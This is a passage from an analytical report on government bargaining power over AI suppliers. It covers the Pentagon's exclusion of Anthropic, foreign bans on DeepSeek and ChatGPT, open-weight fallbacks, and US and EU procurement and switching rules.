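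The Pentagon's success was incomplete. It accepted some written limits from OpenAI within days, so rivals did not simply sign whatever it wanted. It also gave up Anthropic's later models, at least officially. Administration officials also disagreed about the policy. In early September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

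Anthropic's supporters can argue that the threat failed because it did not change the company's behaviour. Anthropic refused to comply and kept both limits. Its quarterly revenue also more than tripled by the third quarter, but that growth is weak evidence of the threat's failure, because demand for AI was rising quickly and a court had protected the company from the widest ban.

The two readings mostly address different questions. The state could exclude Anthropic, but threatening to do so did not win the concession. Each side also came to need the other less. The Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks, and Anthropic has grown so much that the old contract would hardly affect its financial results. If they negotiated again, the Pentagon could more easily refuse Anthropic's limits, but another threat to stop buying Claude would worry Anthropic even less than the first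 one.

In June, Hegseth wrote that the department had removed Anthropic from its building "forever". This further reduced his bargaining power because it left the company little to gain by conceding. The government's remaining power over the company comes mostly from actions that affect its whole business, such as export controls or a ban that also covers its private customers.

### Whether other laboratories gave way or were already willing

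The public record doesn't show that the exclusion frightened other suppliers into accepting all lawful uses, which would be a much bigger gain for the Pentagon than a replacement for Claude. xAI had accepted those terms before the ultimatum. Google had removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its principles in February 2025, a year before the dispute. Axios reported in mid-February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their restrictions on ordinary users when the Pentagon used their models for unclassified work.

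OpenAI is the most plausible example of deterrence. On February 26 Altman told his staff that the company shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a day later he accepted a contract based on allowing use for all lawful purposes. He may have feared the same treatment as Anthropic. He may also have believed that OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent those uses better than a contract clause would, or wanted the business Anthropic was about to lose.

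OpenAI deferred to the government again in June. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would release its next models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step". Fear is a reasonable explanation, since a rival had just lost two products overnight. But an executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary process for working with the government on new models, and OpenAI may have agreed that its own models needed a careful release.

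Contract drafts from before February 27 would help to separate these explanations. If OpenAI or Google asked for firm limits in January and dropped them in March, the exclusion probably influenced them. If their early drafts already allowed all lawful uses, the exclusion did not. Contracts with other customers would also help, because a laboratory that insists on limits when it sells to a police force or a foreign ministry, but not to the Pentagon, is probably responding to the Pentagon's power.

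The court rulings provide another way to tell deterred suppliers from willing ones. A deterred supplier should have asked for more after the California judgment in August and less after the D.C. Circuit's ruling in September, while a willing one would have asked for much the same terms throughout. But the rulings came only four weeks apart, so few companies would have negotiated under both. Contracts that come up for renewal while Anthropic's request for a rehearing is pending will be more informative, if they are made public.

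## Comparison across states: governments that buy AI from abroad

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it could turn to several other American companies subject to American law. A government that buys its AI from abroad is usually in a weaker position, because the supplier hardly needs its contracts and the supplier's home government may defend the company or cut off the service.

Woodward and Rogoyski (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026) call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states". They cite estimates that the two producers control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and make all of the top 50 models. Rich countries can be dependent too. Britain has strong AI research but no frontier developer of its own, since Google's parent company owns the London laboratory DeepMind.

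### What a dependent state can build for itself

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. It needs 130 to 180 megawatts, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no dependent state is on a credible path to training frontier models independently.

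Matching an older model costs much less than matching the newest one, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed would fall to an eighth in two years. A determined state can therefore build something like last year's model, but its supplier will already be selling a better one.

Woodward and Rogoyski think even states starting with almost nothing can afford the capabilities in the table below. The last column applies the bargaining model from earlier.

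| Capability | Rough cost | Effect on a threat to exclude a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sensitive work has somewhere to go |
| Control over data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | The state keeps the data it needs to adapt a replacement |
| Models adapted to national languages and priorities | Under $10 million each | Some tasks no longer need the foreign model |
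| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials know how good the substitute is |

All four make it easier for the state to leave a foreign supplier, but none gives the supplier more reason to fear its departure.

About 70% of the national AI projects in one index involve at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A state with a domestic data centre full of American chips still depends on the United States for new ones, although the installed chips keep working, much as Huawei's base stations did.

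Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a layered strategy in which a state builds these capabilities, negotiates guarantees of access with the producers, keeps open-weight models as a fallback and shares computing facilities with its neighbours. They also want the state to keep spending on ordinary cyber security, because AI-run attacks still mostly exploit old weaknesses such as unpatched software.

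### Banning DeepSeek before anyone needed it

A government can exclude a supplier most easily before its staff rely on the product. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its popular chatbot in January 2025. On February 4, Australia ordered government bodies to prevent the chatbot's use or installation (Department of Home Affairs, *PSPF Direction Update*, 2025). Two days later, South Korea blocked it on official devices (Lim, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*, 2025). Taiwan and several American states also banned it from government devices, and Italy banned it nationwide (GZERO Media, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*).

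No public figures seem to exist on how many officials used DeepSeek before the bans. AFP's *Australia bans China's DeepSeek on govt devices over security risks* (2025) notes that the chatbot had come out only the month before, so few offices could have built anything on it. The bans probably ended some experiments by individual staff and prevented later use. Because they disrupted so little, they are weak evidence that the same governments could remove a supplier they depended on.

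The bans also differed in how they treated the model itself, which anyone can download and run without sending data to DeepSeek. In the Australian state of Victoria, the government's *Administrative Guideline* defined the banned products as anything DeepSeek supplied "directly or indirectly". It is arguable whether that covers a copy hosted by another company. India, by contrast, looked for ways to use the model while protecting its data, according to Roy Choudhury's *Australia latest to ban usage of DeepSeek in government devices*.

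### Removing AI services that staff already use

On October 26, 2026, Sweden blocked ChatGPT and Claude on the computers of the prime minister's staff and the ministries. Some employees had been using them even though the government had no agreement with the companies to protect the information employees entered, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The government now redirects employees to Microsoft's Copilot, which it had approved after a risk assessment.

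The Swedish government's block on ChatGPT and Claude applied to the web versions, according to Euronews' *Le gouvernement suédois bloque ChatGPT et Claude pour la sécurité des données* (2026). InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп'ютерах* (2026) reports that some staff can still use both models through an internal platform called Intric. Sweden therefore changed how its staff access American AI without removing either American supplier from its services.

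France went further in June 2026. It barred officials from tools such as ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), and announced an assistant built with the French company Mistral. The assistant is for about a million state employees, according to *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (Stanciuc, 2026). *法国将为公职人员配备“主权可控”的AI工具* (Luo, 2026) reports that the government admitted in documents that some officials had turned to unsafe AI tools because they had no suitable ones. Without a substitute, a ban might have pushed more officials to use AI tools on their own phones and accounts.

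The French finance ministry replaced a Chinese AI model in a day. Since early June, about 100 Treasury staff had been testing an assistant that ran on Alibaba's Qwen, and several complained of slanted answers about China. One senior official thought this very serious for advice on trade policy, according to L'Informaticien's *Bercy débranche Qwen AI après des soupçons de biais prochinois*. The ministry stopped the trial on June 23 and had a Mistral model in place the next day, according to Clubic's *IA chinoise* (2026). After only three weeks of trials, it depended very little on Qwen. The Pentagon, which had classified networks and far more software built around Claude, took more than seven months to replace it.

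The closest case to a government removing an embedded American supplier involves Palantir, which is not a frontier developer. On June 16 the French prime minister announced that the domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir's data tools with a system from the French company ChapsVision. The service had renewed Palantir's contract only six months earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*). The same day, Palantir denied that its agreement was ending (Intelligence Online, 2026, *Palantir contre Lecornu*). France has announced that it intends to replace Palantir but has not yet shown that it can.

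There seems to be no public case of a foreign government removing an American frontier model that its services already relied on, though one could have happened quietly. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments disclose purchases of AI less often than projects to build it, and gives the example of a 12-month agreement between Australia and OpenAI. A government with a contract that short can leave by letting it expire, without calling the supplier a risk.

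### Pressure through market access

A ministry's contract is worth little to a company that earns billions of dollars a quarter. Access to a whole country's customers is worth more, and a regulator can restrict that access even if the government has never bought anything from the company.

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It said OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within two days. On April 11 the authority set out the changes it required, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after explaining more fully how it used personal data, adding an age check for Italian users and giving Europeans a form to object to their data being used in training.

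The order changed OpenAI's conduct in 29 days, partly because OpenAI only had to add notices and forms, not give up a limit it had publicly defended. OpenAI may also have feared that other European regulators would follow and that it would then lose much more than its Italian customers. The interruption mainly hurt Italian users rather than the Garante, so the Garante had little reason to back down. That made its threat credible, as a minister's can be when other offices bear the losses.

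DeepSeek responded differently to the Garante in January 2025, saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A company with little revenue in a country has little to lose if it is shut out. GZERO Media points out that virtual private networks can hide a user's location, so some users will keep using the service anyway.

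European privacy law also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Four percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1.3 billion, more than six times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Competition law allows fines of up to 10%, but an authority that accuses a company of abusing its market power must first show that the company has a dominant position. That is difficult while several companies compete to sell frontier models.

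These laws are poor tools for winning contract terms. A data protection authority in the European Union must act independently of the government and can require only what the law requires, so a defence ministry that wanted a supplier to permit all lawful uses of its AI could not ask the authority to demand this. A government could threaten to close its market by passing a new law, but its own companies would then lose the product too.

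Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a commercial reason to keep serving foreign customers. Governments could turn some of that revenue into bargaining power by buying jointly. Suppose a concession would cost a supplier 4% of its revenue because it would have to offer the same terms to everyone. A country that provides 2% of its revenue could not win the concession by threatening to leave, but a group that provides 10% could, if the supplier believed its members would all leave together.

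If several governments threatened a supplier together, it could try to split them by offering one a discount. European states have found it hard to act together against a supplier, as their uneven restrictions on Huawei showed. So far, governments seem to have pooled their resources mainly to develop alternatives. In November 2025, for example, France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply AI for public administration, as Lu and colleagues describe.

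A few dependent states control something that AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in machines for printing advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using such strengths in negotiations over access to AI. The Netherlands or Taiwan could do great harm by withholding these products, but they would also damage their own industries and their relations with Washington, so a threat to withhold them over a software contract would be hard to believe.

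### Open-weight models as an outside option

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A state that stores a copy on its own servers can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. If talks with a closed supplier fail, the state can at least fall back on that model.

The best open models are Chinese, and how far they trail the leading closed models depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government testers measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On another test with 41 tasks, it never gained full control of a program,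 while the most capable closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them. The leading American companies have also released stronger models since July. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older or weaker model is often enough for work such as sorting security logs or reviewing code. A government could therefore have a good alternative to its current supplier for most of its office work but a poor one for cyber defence.

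Downloading the weights costs almost nothing, but running them takes expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together for Kimi K3. A state that uses the model through a foreign cloud company can lose access, much as it could with a closed model, so it needs a stored copy and enough computing power to run it without that company.

French officials have treated the risk from Chinese models differently depending on the task. About a month after the finance ministry dropped Qwen, the state's digital agency began testing DeepSeek V4 Flash on its own AI platform, which more than 70 public projects use. The agency already offered a version of Qwen for writing code, according to *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026). It warned users that DeepSeek's answers might be censored. Censorship matters less for writing code than for advising ministers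 on China, though code from any model can contain security flaws.

A model's nationality also predicts its bias only roughly. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) reports on more than 4,400 answers that models offered by European companies gave to questions on subjects sensitive to Beijing. GLM, a Chinese model that Mistral offers, repeated propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English. But Mistral's own Medium model also denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, though never in French or English. A ministry whose staff write in French could therefore avoid most of the bias by replacing Qwen with Mistral's own model, but a ministry that analyses Chinese documents might not.

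Relying on Chinese models can also cause trouble with Washington. In July, American officials were reportedly considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. Mistral began hosting the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on August 11, although the model's developer had been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025. Four days later, Washington said it would ask its partners to choose sides, according to Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois*. Beijing could also stop its companies from releasing their next models openly. Neither government can delete the copies a state already holds, but those copies will gradually fall behind newer models.

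### When the supplier's own government cuts it off

A buyer that excludes a supplier chooses when to start and can phase the product out. When the supplier's government withdraws a product, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, the buyer bears the switching cost at once and gets no concession in return. The supplier may be unable to keep serving the buyer even if it wants to.

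The two risks require different substitutes. A ministry that prepares a second American model can more credibly threaten to drop the first, but a wider American export ban could cut off both. A stored Chinese model would remain available under such a ban, though the ministry might not trust it with sensitive work. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, along with an open-weight fallback.

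Preparing for withdrawal can still strengthen a buyer's position in a contract dispute. In the worked example, preparing the substitute reduced the cost of suddenly losing the current model from 800 to 450. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a foreign government's order would cut off the model at the start of the period, that preparation would save the agency 35 on average. Under Nash's formula, it would also improve the terms the agency could expect from the supplier by 175. An agency that counted only the risk of withdrawal would therefore spend too little on preparation.

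Better terms from a supplier do not bind the supplier's government, so a dependent state may have to negotiate with both. Britain is paying for more public computing power, model testing and domestic AI companies, but it lost access to the two models in June like everyone else. The United Arab Emirates secured an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

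## Procurement rules meant to keep a change of supplier possible

Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake. He was worried about falling behind the best AI, not about contract terms, but having several suppliers also makes a threat to exclude one of them more credible. American officials wrote rules against dependence on one supplier before the dispute over Claude and have written more since. The rules indicate what officials think makes a supplier replaceable, but agencies have only partly followed them.

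### Several suppliers at once

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that now have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI and Google make frontier models. Nvidia makes chips and open-weight models, Reflection is a start-up working on open-weight models, and the other three mainly supply cloud computing. An office that wants to replace one frontier model with another therefore has only about three candidates, whereas in February Claude was the only model available.

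Signing an agreement also doesn't move any work to a new model. When the Pentagon announced the deals in May, how it planned to use the new tools was unclear, according to *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026). GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The platform, which more than 1.3 million people had used by the spring, therefore depended on one company's models for almost nine months, including six after the ban on Claude.

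In June, President Trump made buying from several suppliers official policy for national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". A draft in April had already urged agencies to use several providers, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026). The deadline passed in October at the latest, but agencies don't have to publish their new procedures, so outsiders can't easily check whether they complied.

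Dividing the work among suppliers can weaken a threat to exclude one of them as well as strengthen it. In the worked example, the supplier stood to lose 720 from exclusion and 650 from conceding, so it should have conceded. If the agency had already given a quarter of the work to a rival, the supplier would have stood to lose only 540 from exclusion, so it should have refused. A second model that is ready but seldom used avoids this problem, because the first supplier still has all its business at stake.

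### A second model that is ready to run

A standby model needs permission to run on the agency's network, a connection to the agency's data, and tests on the agency's own tasks. Someone has to repeat the tests whenever the standby model or the current one changes, or the agency will know only how earlier versions compared.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, is the main American rule on testing AI products. It directs agencies to test competing products before choosing one, where practicable, and to write contracts that let them keep testing afterwards, for example every three or six months. For independent tests, agencies must use their own data, which should resemble their real work and be inaccessible to the supplier. A supplier that could see the questions could train its model to answer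 them. Having its own test set also makes it easier for an agency to change supplier, because it can run the same questions on a rival's model.

The General Services Administration (GSA) now requires contractors to warn agencies of model changes, under a standard clause for buying language models that took effect on October 19, 2026. A June draft required 30 days' notice before a contractor added or replaced a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, writes that the final clause combines notice of a change with access to the successor model and tests by the buyer. These terms help an agency move to its current supplier's next model, but they don't give it an approved model from another supplier.

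The budget office also encourages agencies to favour suppliers with well-documented interfaces, which make it easier to build a software layer that translates requests for whichever model the agency chooses. But such a layer did not make the developers in Kim's data noticeably quicker to leave a retired model.

### What the agency owns and what the supplier must hand over

An agency that leaves a supplier needs to take its prompts, documents, test results and past answers with it. Vought's memorandum calls for contract terms that make data and models portable and give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract. GSA's June draft required contractors to support the export of government data in open or standard formats. Under the draft, the government would also keep its rights in its inputs and outputs, and the contractor would keep the model, according to Crowell & Moring's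 *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft omitted GSA's earlier proposal for a licence covering any lawful government purpose.

Prompts that an agency's staff type into a model would probably count as the government's own inputs, but a contractor's prompts are harder to classify. The final clause protects a contractor's "background data", which includes material it developed independently of the contract, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If a contractor uses the same library of prompts for all its customers, an agency that leaves may have to write its own.

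The software around the model is a bigger gap. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. The platform holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. Palantir's efforts to make models interchangeable therefore reduce the Pentagon's dependence on any one model maker, but not its dependence on Palantir. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to run the data systems, though they accept that this would be less efficient at first.

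The Pentagon has changed its main contractor on this project before. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that produced the system, after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract. But the project was only about a year old, and the military had built much less on it.

Rules on transition support are meant to keep the old supplier helping during the move. Under Vought's memorandum, an agency that decides not to extend a contract should immediately start planning the data transfer, including the data's format and the date when access ends. GSA's final clause can make a contractor pay towards the cost of removing its model, but only if the agency ends the contract because of the contractor's failings. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that this payment is capped at 25% of the affected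 order, so on a $1 million order the agency could recover at most $250,000, even if replacing the model cost several times that. In a dispute like the one over Claude, the Pentagon would also have had to show that refusing a new term breached the old contract.

### Models on government-controlled machines

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways for a government to buy a model. It can send requests to the supplier's servers and pay for each one, which is quick to set up but makes the government rely on the supplier for security and availability. It can also buy a private copy, sometimes inside a cloud that it has approved. A private copy takes more work to configure and is poor value if people seldom use it, but the model version does not change unexpectedly.

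The June presidential memorandum makes this kind of control a goal for all national security systems. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract clause can forbid a company to switch off a model, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can still switch it off and argue about the breach later. Only a copy on machines the company cannot reach prevents this.

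The military's deployed copies of Claude already came close to this standard. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement looks harder to reconcile with it, though the Pentagon may have dealt with this in unpublished terms.

### Where the American rules did not reach

Vought's memorandum was ten months old when Hegseth threatened Anthropic, but it had had little effect on the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. It applies only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals after that date, and the Pentagon had signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025. The memorandum also exempts the intelligence agencies, AI that is part of a national security system, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally in its own work. Those exemptions cover the classified networks and many of the coding tools from which Claude was hardest to remove.

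The memorandum still seems to be in force for civilian agencies, since the OECD added it to a register of AI policies in July (*OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)*, 2026). One recent deal partly follows its advice. In October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies 40% off the price of using Claude, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). An agency can therefore keep Claude as a second model and pay only for what it uses. But the memorandum also warns against exclusive discounts that concentrate spending on one supplier, and a discount this large could do that if rivals don't match it.

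GSA's clause may reach further, because contracting officers can add it to existing contracts and it overrides conflicting terms of service. However, it is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking is yet to come.

### Two European approaches

The European Union regulates the seller through its Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025. The act lets a customer leave a cloud provider with no more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can justify the delay, and keep the service running in the meantime. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for the switch.

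The act covers services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, including software delivered over the internet. It doesn't name language models. A model that answers requests from its maker's servers probably fits the definition, although a supplier could argue that it sells answers rather than computing resources. A model that an agency runs on its own machines does not fit, because there is no remote service to switch from.

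Even where the Data Act applies, it mainly secures the customer's own data. The supplier can keep its trade secrets, which would include the model's weights. A ministry could retrieve its files and prompts within 30 days but still lack another model that handled them as well.

Since January 17, 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also regulated buyers that are banks, insurers or other financial firms. If a firm relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function, it must identify alternatives, write an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Its contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. These rules would cover a hosted language model that a bank used to approve loans, but they don't apply to ministries.

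| Rule | Applies from | Who must comply | Must the buyer test a way out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum | September 30, 2025, for new solicitations and renewals | Most agencies, except for intelligence and national security systems | No, only the products it buys |
| US presidential memorandum | June 2026 | National security agencies | No, but they must make room for several suppliers |
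| GSA clause | October 19, 2026 | Contractors that sell language models through GSA | No |
| EU Data Act | September 12, 2025 | Cloud providers | No |
| EU financial-sector rules | January 17, 2025 | Banks, insurers and similar firms | Yes, for critical or important functions |

The financial rules come closest to the policy the bargaining model implies, because they require a tested plan, which lowers the switching cost before any dispute begins. But a firm can comply by testing its plan in a desk exercise, which doesn't prove that it could move its real work in time. A stricter rule would require an agency to run a sample of live tasks on the standby model every few months and record what failed.

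### What the precautions cost

Every additional model needs its own approval. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product reached GenAI.mil only after months of security testing, even for unclassified work. Suppose that approving a standby model and keeping it current costs 108 over the three years of the worked example, and that having it ready would save the agency 350 if it suddenly lost its main model. The savings alone would justify the expense if the chance of such a loss is above about 31%. The expense could be justified at a lower chance if having a standby also led the present supplier to offer better terms.

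Software that has to work with several models may also use each of them less well. The tests of coding agents showed that a model can do much better in one harness than in another, so an agency that insists on a single harness for all its models gives up some performance. The loss is small for a small office that uses AI to summarise letters, but it could be large for a team that depends on long-running coding agents.

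Several suppliers may still share a weakness. Two models on the same cloud can both stop if the cloud fails, and many developers rely on the same makers of advanced chips. For this reason, Lu and colleagues advise governments to diversify their hardware, technical experts and energy suppliers as well as their software vendors. Shared hardware matters less in a contract dispute, because a dispute with one model maker doesn't normally stop the others from using the same cloud. It could matter more if the cloud company sided with the model maker, and Amazon and Google, which both provide cloud services, have invested in Anthropic.

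### Whether easier exit invites arbitrary punishment

A high switching cost also restrains officials who want to exclude a supplier for bad reasons. In the worked example, an official who values punishing a critic at 300 would leave the critic alone if exclusion cost 800, but not if a cleared substitute had cut the cost to 162. SpaceX probably kept its main contracts in 2025 because the government could not replace it. The president might have carried out his threat to cancel them if every precaution in this section had been in place.

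A government's dependence on an AI supplier does not reliably protect that supplier from sanctions, and it did not protect Anthropic. Dependence also gives the most protection to the suppliers that are hardest to replace, whatever their conduct, and none to a small company with many competitors.

The June presidential memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its principles. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires the relationship. A company that is hard to replace could therefore receive a waiver, while one with a ready substitute would lose its contract for the same conduct.

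Those who favour making it easier to change suppliers can reply that courts and procedures should restrain the state. This is the better principle, because difficulty in switching obstructs justified and spiteful exclusions equally, while a court can distinguish between them, as Judge Lin did in August.

However, the law gives suppliers the least protection for the sales that easier exit puts at risk, since a judge will rarely make an agency resume buying. The presidential memorandum states that it creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government. GSA's June draft offered a modest safeguard by requiring an agency to give the contractor written notice, an explanation and a chance to correct the problem before ending a contract for cause and charging the contractor for removing its model. The draft also let the government suspend a model only until the contractor had fixed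 its performance, whereas the final clause allows suspension "at any time".
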